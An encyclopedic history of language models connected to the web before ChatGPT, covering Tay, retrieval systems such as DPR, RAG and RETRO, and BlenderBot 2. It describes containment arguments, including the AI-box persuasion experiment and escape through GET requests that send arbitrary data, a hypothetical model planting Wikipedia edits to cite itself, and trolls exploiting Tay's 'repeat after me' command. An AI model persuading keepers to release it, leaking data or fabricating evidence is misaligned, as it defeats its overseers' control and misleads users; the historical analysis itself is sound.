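# Web-connected language model research systems before ChatGPT

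## What connecting a language model to the web involves

Between March 2016 and November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, several companies connected conversational or question-answering programs to the internet. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the people who wrote to it. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) gave its BlenderBot chatbots access to a search engine. OpenAI trained a model, WebGPT, to browse web pages. Google gave its dialogue model LaMDA external tools, and DeepMind built models that answered questions from search results. By late 2022, programmers outside these companies were building similar systems with open-source software.

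"Internet access" meant different things for different systems. Some models of the period only read pages that their developers had saved months earlier, while Tay posted in public. These differences matter for judging the risks and for the recurring question of whether anyone required evidence that a system was safe before connecting it.

### Why researchers added search

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of writing and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words that really came next become more probable. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model underlying WebGPT, has 175 billion weights. When training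 ends, the weights stop changing, and the finished model has no documents to consult, so it can use only what its weights retain from the training text.

A language model's knowledge has a cut-off date because its weights hold nothing about events after its training text ends. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), the Facebook paper behind BlenderBot 2, described a model's facts as "frozen in time at the point of model training". Its examples of what such a model misses include the latest sports scores and newly released films. Developers can retrain on newer text, but that is expensive and the new model immediately starts to become outdated.

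The other consequence is hallucination, in which a model makes a plausible statement that is false or has no source. Komeili and colleagues compared it to lossy compression. Training compresses a huge quantity of writing into a much smaller set of numbers, and detail is lost, as it is in a heavily compressed photograph. The model still produces an answer when the detail is missing. If a user asks where a minor painter was born, it will name a place whether or not its weights hold the right one. The same thing can happen with a question about last week's news, so the two weaknesses often occur together. They were the two reasons Komeili and colleagues gave for connecting a chatbot to a search engine.

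Language models make some false statements because people often write them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The paper classes this as an imitative falsehood. A model that predicted human text perfectly would still repeat the superstition, so more data or computing power would not help. Most hallucinations are instead failures of prediction, which better training could in principle reduce.

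Once a search adds a page with the painter's birthplace to the model's input, the model can copy the fact instead of reconstructing it from its weights. A superstition is harder to deal with because many web pages repeat it, so the outcome depends on whether the search engine and the model favour reliable pages.

It was hard to measure how much search reduced hallucination. Nakano and colleagues believed that browsing made their model hallucinate less than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because subtle hallucinations were difficult for evaluators to spot. They based their belief partly on earlier work about retrieval and partly on a comparison with answers that humans wrote using the same browser. The model's remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. Komeili and colleagues noted, citing earlier research, that a model given documents has trouble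 choosing between their content and what is stored in its own weights, so it can answer incorrectly even when given a correct page.

### Kinds of connection

In the most cautious arrangement, the model searches a fixed copy of documents that developers downloaded beforehand, such as a dump of Wikipedia or a crawl of the web, instead of the live web. Retrieval means finding documents relevant to an input and giving them to the model before it answers. In one set-up, Komeili and colleagues split about 109 million English web pages from a November 2020 crawl into 250 million passages of 100 words. A program converted each passage into a list of numbers, did the same for the conversation so far, and picked the passages whose numbers were closest to the conversation's.

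With a stored collection, the model's queries can stay on the developers' own machines, and outsiders can't change what the model reads after the copy is made. But the copy becomes outdated over time. Komeili and colleagues also noted that local storage limits the number of documents and that the method forgoes the ranking that commercial search engines have refined over decades.

Live search means sending a query to a search engine when the model runs and using the results. In the version that Komeili and colleagues proposed, one trained component reads the conversation and writes a search query. The search engine, which the developers treat as a black box, returns a few documents, and a second component uses them and the conversation to write the reply. Live search lets the model use information published after its training cut-off date, but it also sends text the model wrote to a company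 outside the laboratory and exposes the model to text written by strangers. The model may wrongly treat some of that text as instructions, a problem that programmers later named prompt injection.

In papers from this period, "search engine" results can come from a model that read only stored pages, not live ones. For their numerical experiments, Komeili and colleagues sent queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine but took only the list of addresses from it. They then looked up the text of those pages in their stored crawl, to make the comparison with the stored methods more direct.

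A model that can only search is limited to what the search engine returns. If it can also follow links, as WebGPT could in December 2021, it can move from page to page and reach sites that no query brought up. Searching and following links together make up read access, the ability to send queries and fetch pages but not to submit forms or post. Write access is the ability to change something on the internet by posting, editing or submitting a form. To show why the distinction matters, Nakano and colleagues gave the example that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. Such an edit is a side effect, a change that a model's action causes in the outside world, whether or not anyone intended it.

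Developers can also let a system learn from its users, so that what the public says to it changes its later behaviour, as Microsoft did with Tay. This is separate from web search, and a system can have either ability without the other. The danger is that anyone who talks to the system can influence how it behaves, whereas the danger of write access is that the model can affect the outside world.

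Developers also decide whether the model can access the web during training, at run time, or both. At run time, when people use the finished model, its weights are fixed, so a bad page can spoil an answer but can't change the weights. During training the weights are still changing, and the results of the model's actions can affect them. This matters most with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and the training procedure strengthens those that earn a high score. Nakano and colleagues thought that if a model with access to web forms happened to plant its own evidence on Wikipedia during training, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the habit, even if no human had ever demonstrated it. Developers also can't test the model's final behaviour until training ends.

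WebGPT had live web access both during training and in use. Developers can instead train a model on a saved record and connect it to the live web only afterwards. In one of the methods that Komeili and colleagues tried, the training documents were the saved results of searches that paid crowdworkers had already made.

### GET and POST requests

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, a shared set of rules under which every request begins with a word for its purpose. Reading roughly corresponds to a GET request, which asks for a page, and writing to a POST request, which submits something such as a comment, an order or a password. According to MDN's *HTTP request methods*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, GET requests "should only retrieve data", while a POST often changes something on the server. Clicking a link normally sends a GET. Submitting a form often sends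 a POST, although search boxes commonly use GET. A developer who wants a model to read but not write can therefore allow GET requests and block the rest, including PUT and DELETE, which replace and remove things.

Web engineers call GET a "safe" method, which MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* defines as one where the sender asks for a read-only operation. Browsers rely on this when they fetch some pages before the user clicks on anything.

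But this safety is a convention about what the sender asks for, and nothing forces the receiving site to honour it. Thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes a passage on this from RFC 7231, a version of the HTTP standard replaced in 2022. Under that version, a site may attach behaviour to a GET that is "potentially harmful" or "not entirely read-only", and the sender is not accountable for it because the sender did not request it. An older version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, says that nobody can ensure that a server produces no side effects in response to a GET, and that "some dynamic resources consider that a feature".

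Most of these side effects are trivial, such as a server logging the visit or a counter going up by one. But if a site's programmer has put "log out", "unsubscribe" or "delete" behind an ordinary link, following the link triggers the action, even when a program is only collecting pages. The rule about accountability settles who is to blame for a deletion, but someone assessing an AI system also has to ask whether the deletion happened.

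A GET request can also send information out, because its address can include any text and the server receives all of it. Search queries are commonly sent this way. A model that can only follow links already on a page is limited to addresses that other people wrote, but one that can write its own addresses can send a message to any server on the web without using POST.

### The older expectation of containment

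Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described that weakness in "read-only" access in a 2002 text about a far more powerful machine. He was answering people who thought such a machine would be harmless in sealed hardware if its only contact with the world was a channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky granted that this might work for "dumber-than-human AI" but held that a much smarter one would persuade its keepers to release it. He tested the claim that year by playing the AI in two private text chats, each at least two hours long, with a volunteer as gatekeeper. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out, kept the conversations secret, and described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". In his rules for later tests, he noted that a real AI could obviously escape through an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests. Armstrong, Sandberg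 and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included minimizing the machine's contact with the outside world among several methods of control. His caveat, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, is that the machine must interact with the world to be useful at all. In an interview excerpt in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom counted denying internet access among the possible controls and said it might be useful in the early stages, but he did not expect any such confinement to hold a superintelligence for long.

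Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) gave the engineering version in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They wanted a container in which researchers could safely test an AI of human-level or greater intelligence whose motives nobody yet understood. Their first requirement was to close off every unintended channel: "Most obviously, this means preventing internet access." Their reason was that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". All of these authors had in mind systems far more capable than any that a laboratory connected to the web before ChatGPT, so this literature did not set a rule that the builders of Tay or WebGPT broke. Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdened developers, and judged that the AI research of 2016 needed only the light kind, which would be about as burdensome as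 using a software library. They wrote that physically cutting a data centre off from the internet imposed "significant costs", so it hardly belonged in the light category.

A safety threshold is a condition that developers must show a system meets before they give it a particular kind of access. Blocking POST requests is a limit, not a threshold, because it applies to every model regardless of what anyone has learned about it. The 2002 sealed-hardware proposal in Yudkowsky's dialogue included a threshold of sorts, because the machine would stay inside until its makers "were convinced it was safe". The speaker who proposes this never says what evidence would convince them.

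## Tay, March 2016: a chatbot that learned from live users

In March 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted a stream of racist and sexist messages in less than a day on Twitter. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Tay would return "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent", but did not say what would give Microsoft that confidence. Microsoft put Tay back online by mistake five days later.

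### The launch and the withdrawal

Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday 23 March. According to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016), the company's research arm and its Bing search unit had built the chatbot. Tay was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It wrote in slang, told jokes and horoscopes, and commented on photographs that people sent it. Lee chose Twitter because it offered a massive group of users, and Microsoft expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it.

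Some users soon began asking Tay about Hitler, race and feminism. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan swapped screenshots and explained to each other how to make Tay repeat racist statements. Others sent it pictures to draw out comments about Hitler. Tay also posted expletives about Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already the target of an online harassment campaign. Quinn responded that designers who fail to ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed at their job.

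Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. Its last tweet, just after midnight on 24 March, said that "humans need sleep now". eWeek put the total at more than 96,000 tweets, which is about 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted the offensive ones, but many were still circulating as screenshots, according to the AFP report *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016).

On 30 March the account came back online and began telling users "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. According to Know Your Meme, it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before going silent again. One blog guessed that someone had hacked it. Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake and that Tay would stay offline while it made adjustments. If so, an operating error bypassed the condition Lee had announced, without any attacker.

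### What Microsoft disclosed

Lee said that before the launch Microsoft had "implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions, but he gave no results. He said the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which is a different aim from finding out what a hostile user could make it do. But he also said that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse and had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

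Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, an older chatbot in China. Lee put its audience at about 40 million people, while Neff and Nagy reported 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. According to Lee, XiaoIce's success led the company to wonder whether a similar chatbot would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture. He did not claim that this success showed Tay would be safe there.

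He did not explain how Tay worked or what the vulnerability was. According to Tay's website, Microsoft had built it from "relevant public data" that had been "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". Neff and Nagy report that the training material also included the repartee of improvisational comedians.

Press accounts disagreed about whether Tay had content filters. Spokane Public Radio (2016) wrote that chatbot makers usually block words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay "apparently had no such safeguard". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cited sources at Microsoft who said Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Both accounts could be true, since a vulgarity filter would not block praise of Hitler that contained no swear words.

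Neff and Nagy give the most detailed outside description of how Tay worked. They write that Tay used XiaoIce's technology, which stores recorded conversations, searches them for exchanges like the current one, and ranks the possible answers. XiaoIce's developers claimed that their stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations. Such a program mostly picks sentences that people have already written. But Neff and Nagy relied largely on what the developers had said about XiaoIce, and state that they did not set out to show Tay's inner workings.

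### Repeating and learning

Tay could have produced offensive text by repeating what a user dictated or by adapting to earlier conversations. The repeating is well documented. Walker (2016) reported on the day of the shutdown that Tay would send back whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) credited another blogger with finding examples in tweets and replies, and found further evidence on 4chan. Repeating requires no learning, because the program only has to copy the user's words.

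Why Tay had this feature is less certain. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argued that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library that matches patterns in a message to scripted replies, and that Microsoft overlooked it while adding rules to thwart trolls. Microsoft did not confirm this. Lee never said that the repeat command was the vulnerability, although it would fit his description of a specific fault that the company was working to fix.

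The evidence that Tay learned its views from users is weaker. Microsoft encouraged the idea. It promised on the website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and said in a statement that Ingram (2016) quoted on 24 March, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In a fuller statement, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, Microsoft included no such sentence and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

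The repeat command doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. Zeus News reported that when people tweeted the name "Bruce Jenner" at Tay, one reply called Caitlyn Jenner a hero and another said she "isn't a real woman". Nobody had asked Tay to repeat either phrase. Within 15 hours, Tay had also called feminism a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now".

These replies show that Tay did more than repeat what users dictated, but they don't show that it had learned anything that day. It could have taken them from the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch. A program choosing among sentences written by many different people would also be expected to contradict itself. Determining whether Tay had learned would require comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the abuse, or tracing individual replies through Microsoft's logs. Microsoft's apology included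 no such analysis. Even so, learning became the usual explanation. HeraldNet's *Microsoft takes bot ‘Tay’ offline after offensive remarks* (2016), a Bloomberg story, said flatly that Tay learned by "parroting comments and then generating its own answers".

### How Tay differed from the later systems

Tay had limited write access. It could post on Twitter and reply on a few messaging platforms, but nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that it could open web pages, follow links or fill in forms on other sites. Its tweets reached people who had never chosen to talk to it, and deleting them did not remove the copies. BlenderBot 2 and WebGPT, by contrast, could get information from the web but had no public account to post from.

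Tay also did not search the web to answer questions. MIT Technology Review reports that a user asked it to summarize the Wikipedia entry for "inflection point". The magazine's writer replied that Tay probably couldn't, and Tay answered them both with an obscene remark about Taylor Swift. One exchange is weak evidence, but it fits better with Tay matching chat messages to other chat messages than with Tay looking anything up.

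Tay was not a large language model in the present sense. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017, a year after Tay's release. Microsoft disclosed too little to rule out a smaller neural network in the system. Unlike WebGPT, Tay reportedly learned from the public. A hostile WebGPT user could not alter the model that the next person used.

### What researchers concluded

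To study whom people blamed, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and sorted them by theme. Some users saw Tay as a victim that had merely reflected the ugliness of the people around it. Others saw it as a threat and an early sign of technology out of control. Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfying and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that a program's design and its users produce together. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that a bot cannot be directly responsible, because responsibility depends on agency and rationality.

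The sample shows how people reacted but not how common each reaction was, because Neff and Nagy selected tweets that commented on Tay's behaviour and abilities. Their comparison with XiaoIce is more relevant to safety. They argue that functionally similar code behaved well on Chinese networks, which were less public, and badly on Twitter. Nobody outside Microsoft could check how similar the code was, and the language and audience also differed. But if the comparison holds even roughly, billions of trouble-free conversations in one setting were poor evidence of how a chatbot would behave in another.

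Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, put the responsibility on the developer. They focused on "learning software", which they defined as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software is fixed at release, so pre-release tests still apply to the product people use, and engineers can usually trace an error to the code that caused it. Learning software keeps changing after testing. If it uses a neural network, its developers may also be unable to identify which part caused a bad reply or to fix it quickly. They concluded that developers who release such software to the public should expect surprises and bear an extra burden of care, and that failing to foresee the particular attack did not excuse them.

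They said Microsoft should have started with volunteers in a controlled environment, regulating what people said to Tay and recording how it changed. They also called for something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people, and for openness about what developers do not know. Once Tay was public, they said, staff should have monitored it closely enough to stop offensive messages before anyone saw them. At 100 tweets a minute, Microsoft would have needed a large team of moderators or a much slower chatbot to do that.

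Much of this depends on Tay having learned from its users, which remains an inference. If most of the damage came from "repeat after me", the fault was in the program from the start, and a tester could have found it by typing that phrase. *Exploring Possibility Space* took that view and named poor software quality assurance as the root cause. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, also thought that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the state of the art was already higher, though she credited the company with owning its mistake. Monitoring is justified either way, since a moderator can block an offensive message without knowing why Tay produced it.

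*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) used "Instigator (Tay) effect" for cases where a system itself generates harmful content. They distinguished it from the "Yea-sayer (Eliza) effect", named after a 1960s chatbot, in which a system goes along with something harmful that the user has said. Their "Impostor effect" covers unsafe advice in situations such as a medical emergency. They thought better data and modelling choices might remedy the Instigator effect, citing an earlier experiment in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text but still responded badly to abuse. They also warned, with Tay as an example, that users can craft prompts to draw out unsafe replies. The name is a slightly awkward fit, because a program that repeats a slogan on request is closer to the parroting they associate with Eliza. The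 *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) kept the word "Instigator" and cited Tay as one of the best-known cases.

One of Dinan and colleagues' examples involves text that the chatbot's makers had not written. The chatbot, Alana, read out a Washington Post article announcing that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is unsuitable for children. A search engine can supply any number of pages from outside sources. But Dinan and colleagues classified harms by what the user receives, not by where the text came from, so they put this case under the same heading as Tay's abuse of feminists.

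Researchers therefore drew lessons from Tay mostly about offensive output and hostile users. Only one of the tweets that Neff and Nagy reproduce treats an internet connection as the danger, and it is a joke about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Miller and colleagues came closest to a rule about access when they told developers to limit learning software's contact with the public "until it has been thoroughly tested in a controlled environment". That rule would have kept Tay off Twitter, but it would have allowed WebGPT to browse the live web during training, because the model could read the web without talking to the public.

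Lee, however, wrote that good AI development requires repeated trials with many people, "often in public forums", though he also promised "great caution". Microsoft treated public exposure as one way to find a system's faults. Meta made a similar case in 2022 when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public with built-in defences against hostile users.

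## Retrieval from stored text, 2017 to 2021

Anyone on Twitter could affect what Tay posted by writing to it, but the systems that researchers built over the next few years to give models outside knowledge searched only stored collections of text. Researchers usually tested these systems on open-domain question answering, in which a system must answer a factual question without being told which document holds the answer.

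### DrQA and keyword search

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, a question-answering system built at Stanford and Facebook. It searched about five million articles from a December 2016 copy of English Wikipedia. Its retriever, which used no machine learning, compared the words and two-word phrases in the question with those in each article, gave rare ones more weight, and returned five articles. A neural network called the reader then picked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer, so DrQA could only copy answers from the articles, not compose its own.

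Microsoft's AskMSR had already answered questions through a search engine in 2002, relying on the same fact appearing many times across the web. Chen and colleagues deliberately used a single source because they wanted to study reading. The evidence might appear only once in that source, so the program had to read precisely.

The retriever's top five articles included one containing the answer for 77.8% of the questions in SQuAD, a set that people wrote while looking at Wikipedia paragraphs. The figure for Wikipedia's own search engine was 62.7%. The reader got 69.5% of answers exactly right when it had the correct paragraph, but 27.1% when it had to work from the whole of Wikipedia. Some of that drop comes from the questions, which can be ambiguous without the original paragraph. But even with the correct article, the reader scored only 49.4%, often because it chose a sentence on the right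 topic that didn't answer the question.

### How dense retrieval works

Keyword search fails when a question and its answer use different words. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The useful passage calls Sauron a "villain", so a program that matches words may miss it. Their system, DPR, compares numerical representations of meaning instead:

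1. The developers split the collection into passages. DPR had 21,015,324 of them, each 100 words long, from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
2. A neural network, the passage encoder, turns each passage into a vector, which here is a list of 768 numbers. The developers store all the vectors in an index before anyone asks a question.
3. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
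4. The system looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's vector. To get an inner product, multiply the first numbers of the two vectors together, then the second numbers, and so on, and add up the results.
5. The best passages go to the model that produces the answer, along with the question.

Several of the systems also convert the inner products into probabilities:

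p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query))

Here "embed" stands for the encoders, and ∝ means "proportional to". The system divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the question about the bad guy had the vector (2, 1), and the collection held three passages.

| Passage | Vector | Inner product | Exponential | Probability |
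|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the villain Sauron | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 54.6 | 70.5% |
| B, on where the films were shot | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 26.0% |
| C, on a song called "Bad Guy" | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 3.5% |

A keyword search might favour passage C, which contains the words "bad guy". Taking the exponential does not change the order of the passages, so a system that only needs the best ones can skip it and search for the largest inner products. Fast approximate methods do this search without checking every vector.

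Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR's encoders to produce useful vectors by using questions paired with a passage that answered them. Training raised the score of the right passage relative to wrong ones, including passages that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer. A thousand pairs were enough to beat BM25, a standard keyword formula. With the full training set, DPR found an answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 still did better on SQuAD, whose question writers could see the passages and tended to reuse their wording.

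### Learning what to retrieve

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had already found a way to train a retriever without question-passage pairs. Their system, built at Google, hid names and dates in ordinary sentences, retrieved passages and predicted the missing words. If a passage made the correct words more likely, training raised its score. The overall probability of an answer is a weighted sum over passages:

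p(answer | query) = Σ p(passage | query) × p(answer | query, passage)

In the example above, suppose the model gives "Sauron" a probability of 0.9 after reading passage A, 0.2 after B and 0.1 after C. The weighted sum is about 0.69. For each passage, REALM divides the model's probability of the right answer by that sum, subtracts 1 and multiplies by the passage's own probability. The result is +0.21 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.03 for C. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers the other two, without anyone having to label A as the right passage.

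Every change to the passage encoder makes the stored vectors slightly out of date, so Guu and colleagues ran a second job that re-encoded the entire collection about every 500 training steps. When they re-encoded it 30 times less often, accuracy on their development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. Their model, REALM, scored 40.4% on the Natural Questions test, while T5, a model about 30 times larger that answered from its weights alone, scored 34.5%.

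*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG, which generated answers rather than extracting them from passages as REALM and DPR did. RAG joined DPR's retriever to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million weights. Training changed only the question encoder and the generator, leaving the passage vectors fixed, which avoided REALM's constant re-encoding. One version used the same passage for a whole answer, while another could draw on a different passage for each token. Because RAG generated text, it could answer even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, and it got 11.8% of such questions in the Natural Questions dataset right.

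People compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one in each pair written by RAG and the other by BART without retrieval. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. This is more direct evidence that retrieval reduces false statements than the WebGPT team had for browsing, though it covers only one narrow task.

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing RAG's copy of Wikipedia would update its answers without retraining. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked RAG who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy was 12% or less. The answers therefore depended mostly on the stored copy, which someone still had to replace to keep them current. One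 test question in the paper, about the weather in Volcano, California, could not be answered from any stored encyclopedia.

### More passages, and a much larger collection

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced Fusion-in-Decoder. This method encodes each retrieved passage separately with the question, and the decoder, which writes the answer, then uses all of them together. A transformer's computation grows roughly with the square of its input length, so joining 100 passages into one long text requires a lot of it. When passages are encoded separately, the encoding computation grows only in proportion to their number. Moving from 10 passages to 100 added 3.5 percentage points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA. The larger version of the model scored 51.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5%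 for RAG.

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) used a larger collection of stored text in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Their DeepMind model, RETRO, searched 600 billion tokens during most of its training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation. More than half of the larger collection, described in the paper's summary as a "2 trillion token database", was text from the web.

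RETRO was a general language model that retrieved text as it wrote. It divided text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it looked up the stored chunks whose vectors were most similar to that chunk's vector, and fetched each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. The model used this material to predict the next chunk. It measured similarity by the distance between vectors instead of the inner product, and the encoder that produced the vectors stayed fixed.

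Borgeaud and colleagues report that RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of test text, with 25 times fewer weights. Because a model that can search its training data might score well by copying test text it finds there, they removed training documents that closely resembled test documents and measured how performance varied with the remaining overlap. They attribute the gains to both copying and more general use of the retrieved text. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites RETRO and REALM as evidence that retrieval can move knowledge out of a model's weights into an external store.

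### World of Bits: a recorded web for agents

Question-answering systems only had to read, but other researchers were training agents, programs that operate web pages by clicking and typing. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform from Stanford and OpenAI on which an agent received an image of a page and the page's underlying structure, and responded with keyboard and mouse actions.

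Training such an agent on the live web is difficult because reinforcement learning needs a clear definition of success and a task that stays the same from one attempt to the next, but websites change. Shi and colleagues named two main challenges. One was ensuring a well-defined reward and reproducibility, and the other was collecting varied tasks.

For reproducibility, Shi and colleagues saved a browser's requests and the website's responses. When the agent's browser later sends one of the same requests, a program can return the saved response without contacting the site. They called the result a "reproducible offline approximation of the web site". It is only an approximation because an action that nobody took during the recording may require a response that wasn't saved.

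Agents trained by behaviour cloning (copying recorded human actions) and by reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks. The paper's conclusion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, was that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". A recording of a site also lets an agent practise filling in and submitting forms without changing the real site. This would address the danger of side effects during training, but the paper's summary gives reproducibility as the reason for using recordings.

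### Why researchers used fixed copies

The question-answering papers give little justification for using stored text instead of live search. They mostly reused earlier set-ups, which made results easier to compare. DPR, REALM, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder all used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for Natural Questions, as the earlier system ORQA had. Guu and colleagues also reused ORQA's settings "to enable direct comparison". If each team had queried a search engine in a different month, changes in the web could have caused some of the differences in their scores.

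Retrieval also had to be fast, and much of that speed came from doing work in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues spent 8.8 hours encoding their passages on eight graphics processors and another 8.5 hours building the index. After that, DPR could handle 995 questions a second. They chose the inner product partly because it let them compute the passage vectors before any question arrived. For RETRO, a lookup in DeepMind's own database took only about 10 milliseconds, but that was too slow to keep up with training, so Borgeaud and colleagues found the matches for all the training text beforehand and saved them with the data. Sending each lookup to an outside search engine would presumably have been slower still.

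Some systems, but not all, searched stored text so that the retriever could be trained together with the rest of the model. REALM's method needs the vector of every passage and the ability to change the encoder that made it, and a commercial search engine provides neither. But Karpukhin and colleagues got lower accuracy on Natural Questions when they trained their retriever and reader jointly (39.8%) than when they trained them separately (41.5%). In RAG, Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder fixed and trained the question encoder, which raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 41.2% to 44.0% in one version. This still required direct access to the passage vectors.

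The DrQA, DPR, REALM, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder papers do not give containment as a reason for using stored text in their main text. The RAG paper, by Lewis and colleagues, did discuss risks to society. It warned that Wikipedia would probably never be entirely factual or free of bias, and that people might use RAG to write abuse, fake news, spam or phishing messages, or to impersonate others. These risks come from how people use a model's text, and the paper did not list network access among them.

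Fixed copies kept these models off the live web, but only as a by-product of choices about measurement, speed and training. This work set no safety conditions for later teams to meet before connecting their models to the web for fresher information. Jason Weston, who co-authored the DrQA paper, also co-authored the 2021 paper behind BlenderBot 2, in which Facebook moved from stored text to a search engine.

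## BlenderBot 2, July 2021: a search engine inside a chatbot

Facebook released BlenderBot 2 as open-source software on 16 July 2021. Facebook AI's announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), called it the first chatbot that could both search the internet and build a long-term memory. The original BlenderBot, from 2020, could do neither. It still placed the American football player Tom Brady at the New England Patriots after he had won the 2021 Super Bowl with Tampa Bay.

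The search method came from the paper by Komeili, Shuster and Weston, and the memory from a companion paper.

### From conversation to query to reply

Komeili and colleagues proposed a method in which one transformer writes the search query and another writes the reply. The second receives the first 256 tokens of each of five pages from the search engine and encodes each excerpt separately, as in Fusion-in-Decoder.

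The team could train the two models separately, because one needed only examples of good queries and the other only examples of good replies.

The chatbot could not follow links from the pages it received, and it had no write access.

### Wizard of the Internet

Komeili and colleagues collected the training examples by paying crowdworkers to chat in pairs. One worker, the apprentice, played a character with a particular interest, such as tennis or a favourite television show. The other, the wizard, had a search engine beside the chat window. Before replying, the wizard could type a query, open the results and click on useful sentences. In one conversation about the poet Dylan Thomas, the wizard's queries included "dylan thomas poem" and "poets who died young".

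The resulting dataset, Wizard of the Internet, contains 9,633 dialogues and 48,375 searches. Wizards searched on about 85% of their turns. Each click linked a reply to the text it drew on, so the dataset recorded what the wizard searched for, read and then said. A chatbot trained on this data takes over the wizard's role in the conversation.

Earlier datasets of this kind mostly relied on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia accounted for only 8.56% of the searches in the validation data. The rest led to more than a thousand other sites. The team had asked workers for conversations about personal interests, which partly explains this range. The search panel also ran each query with the word "news" added, to encourage topical conversation.

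### Memory across conversations

The original BlenderBot read only the last 128 tokens of a conversation. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) added a store of short notes. After each message, one model summarizes anything new worth keeping, such as the fact that the user has two dogs, or records that there is nothing to keep. Before each reply, a retriever picks the most relevant notes and passes them to the model that writes the reply.

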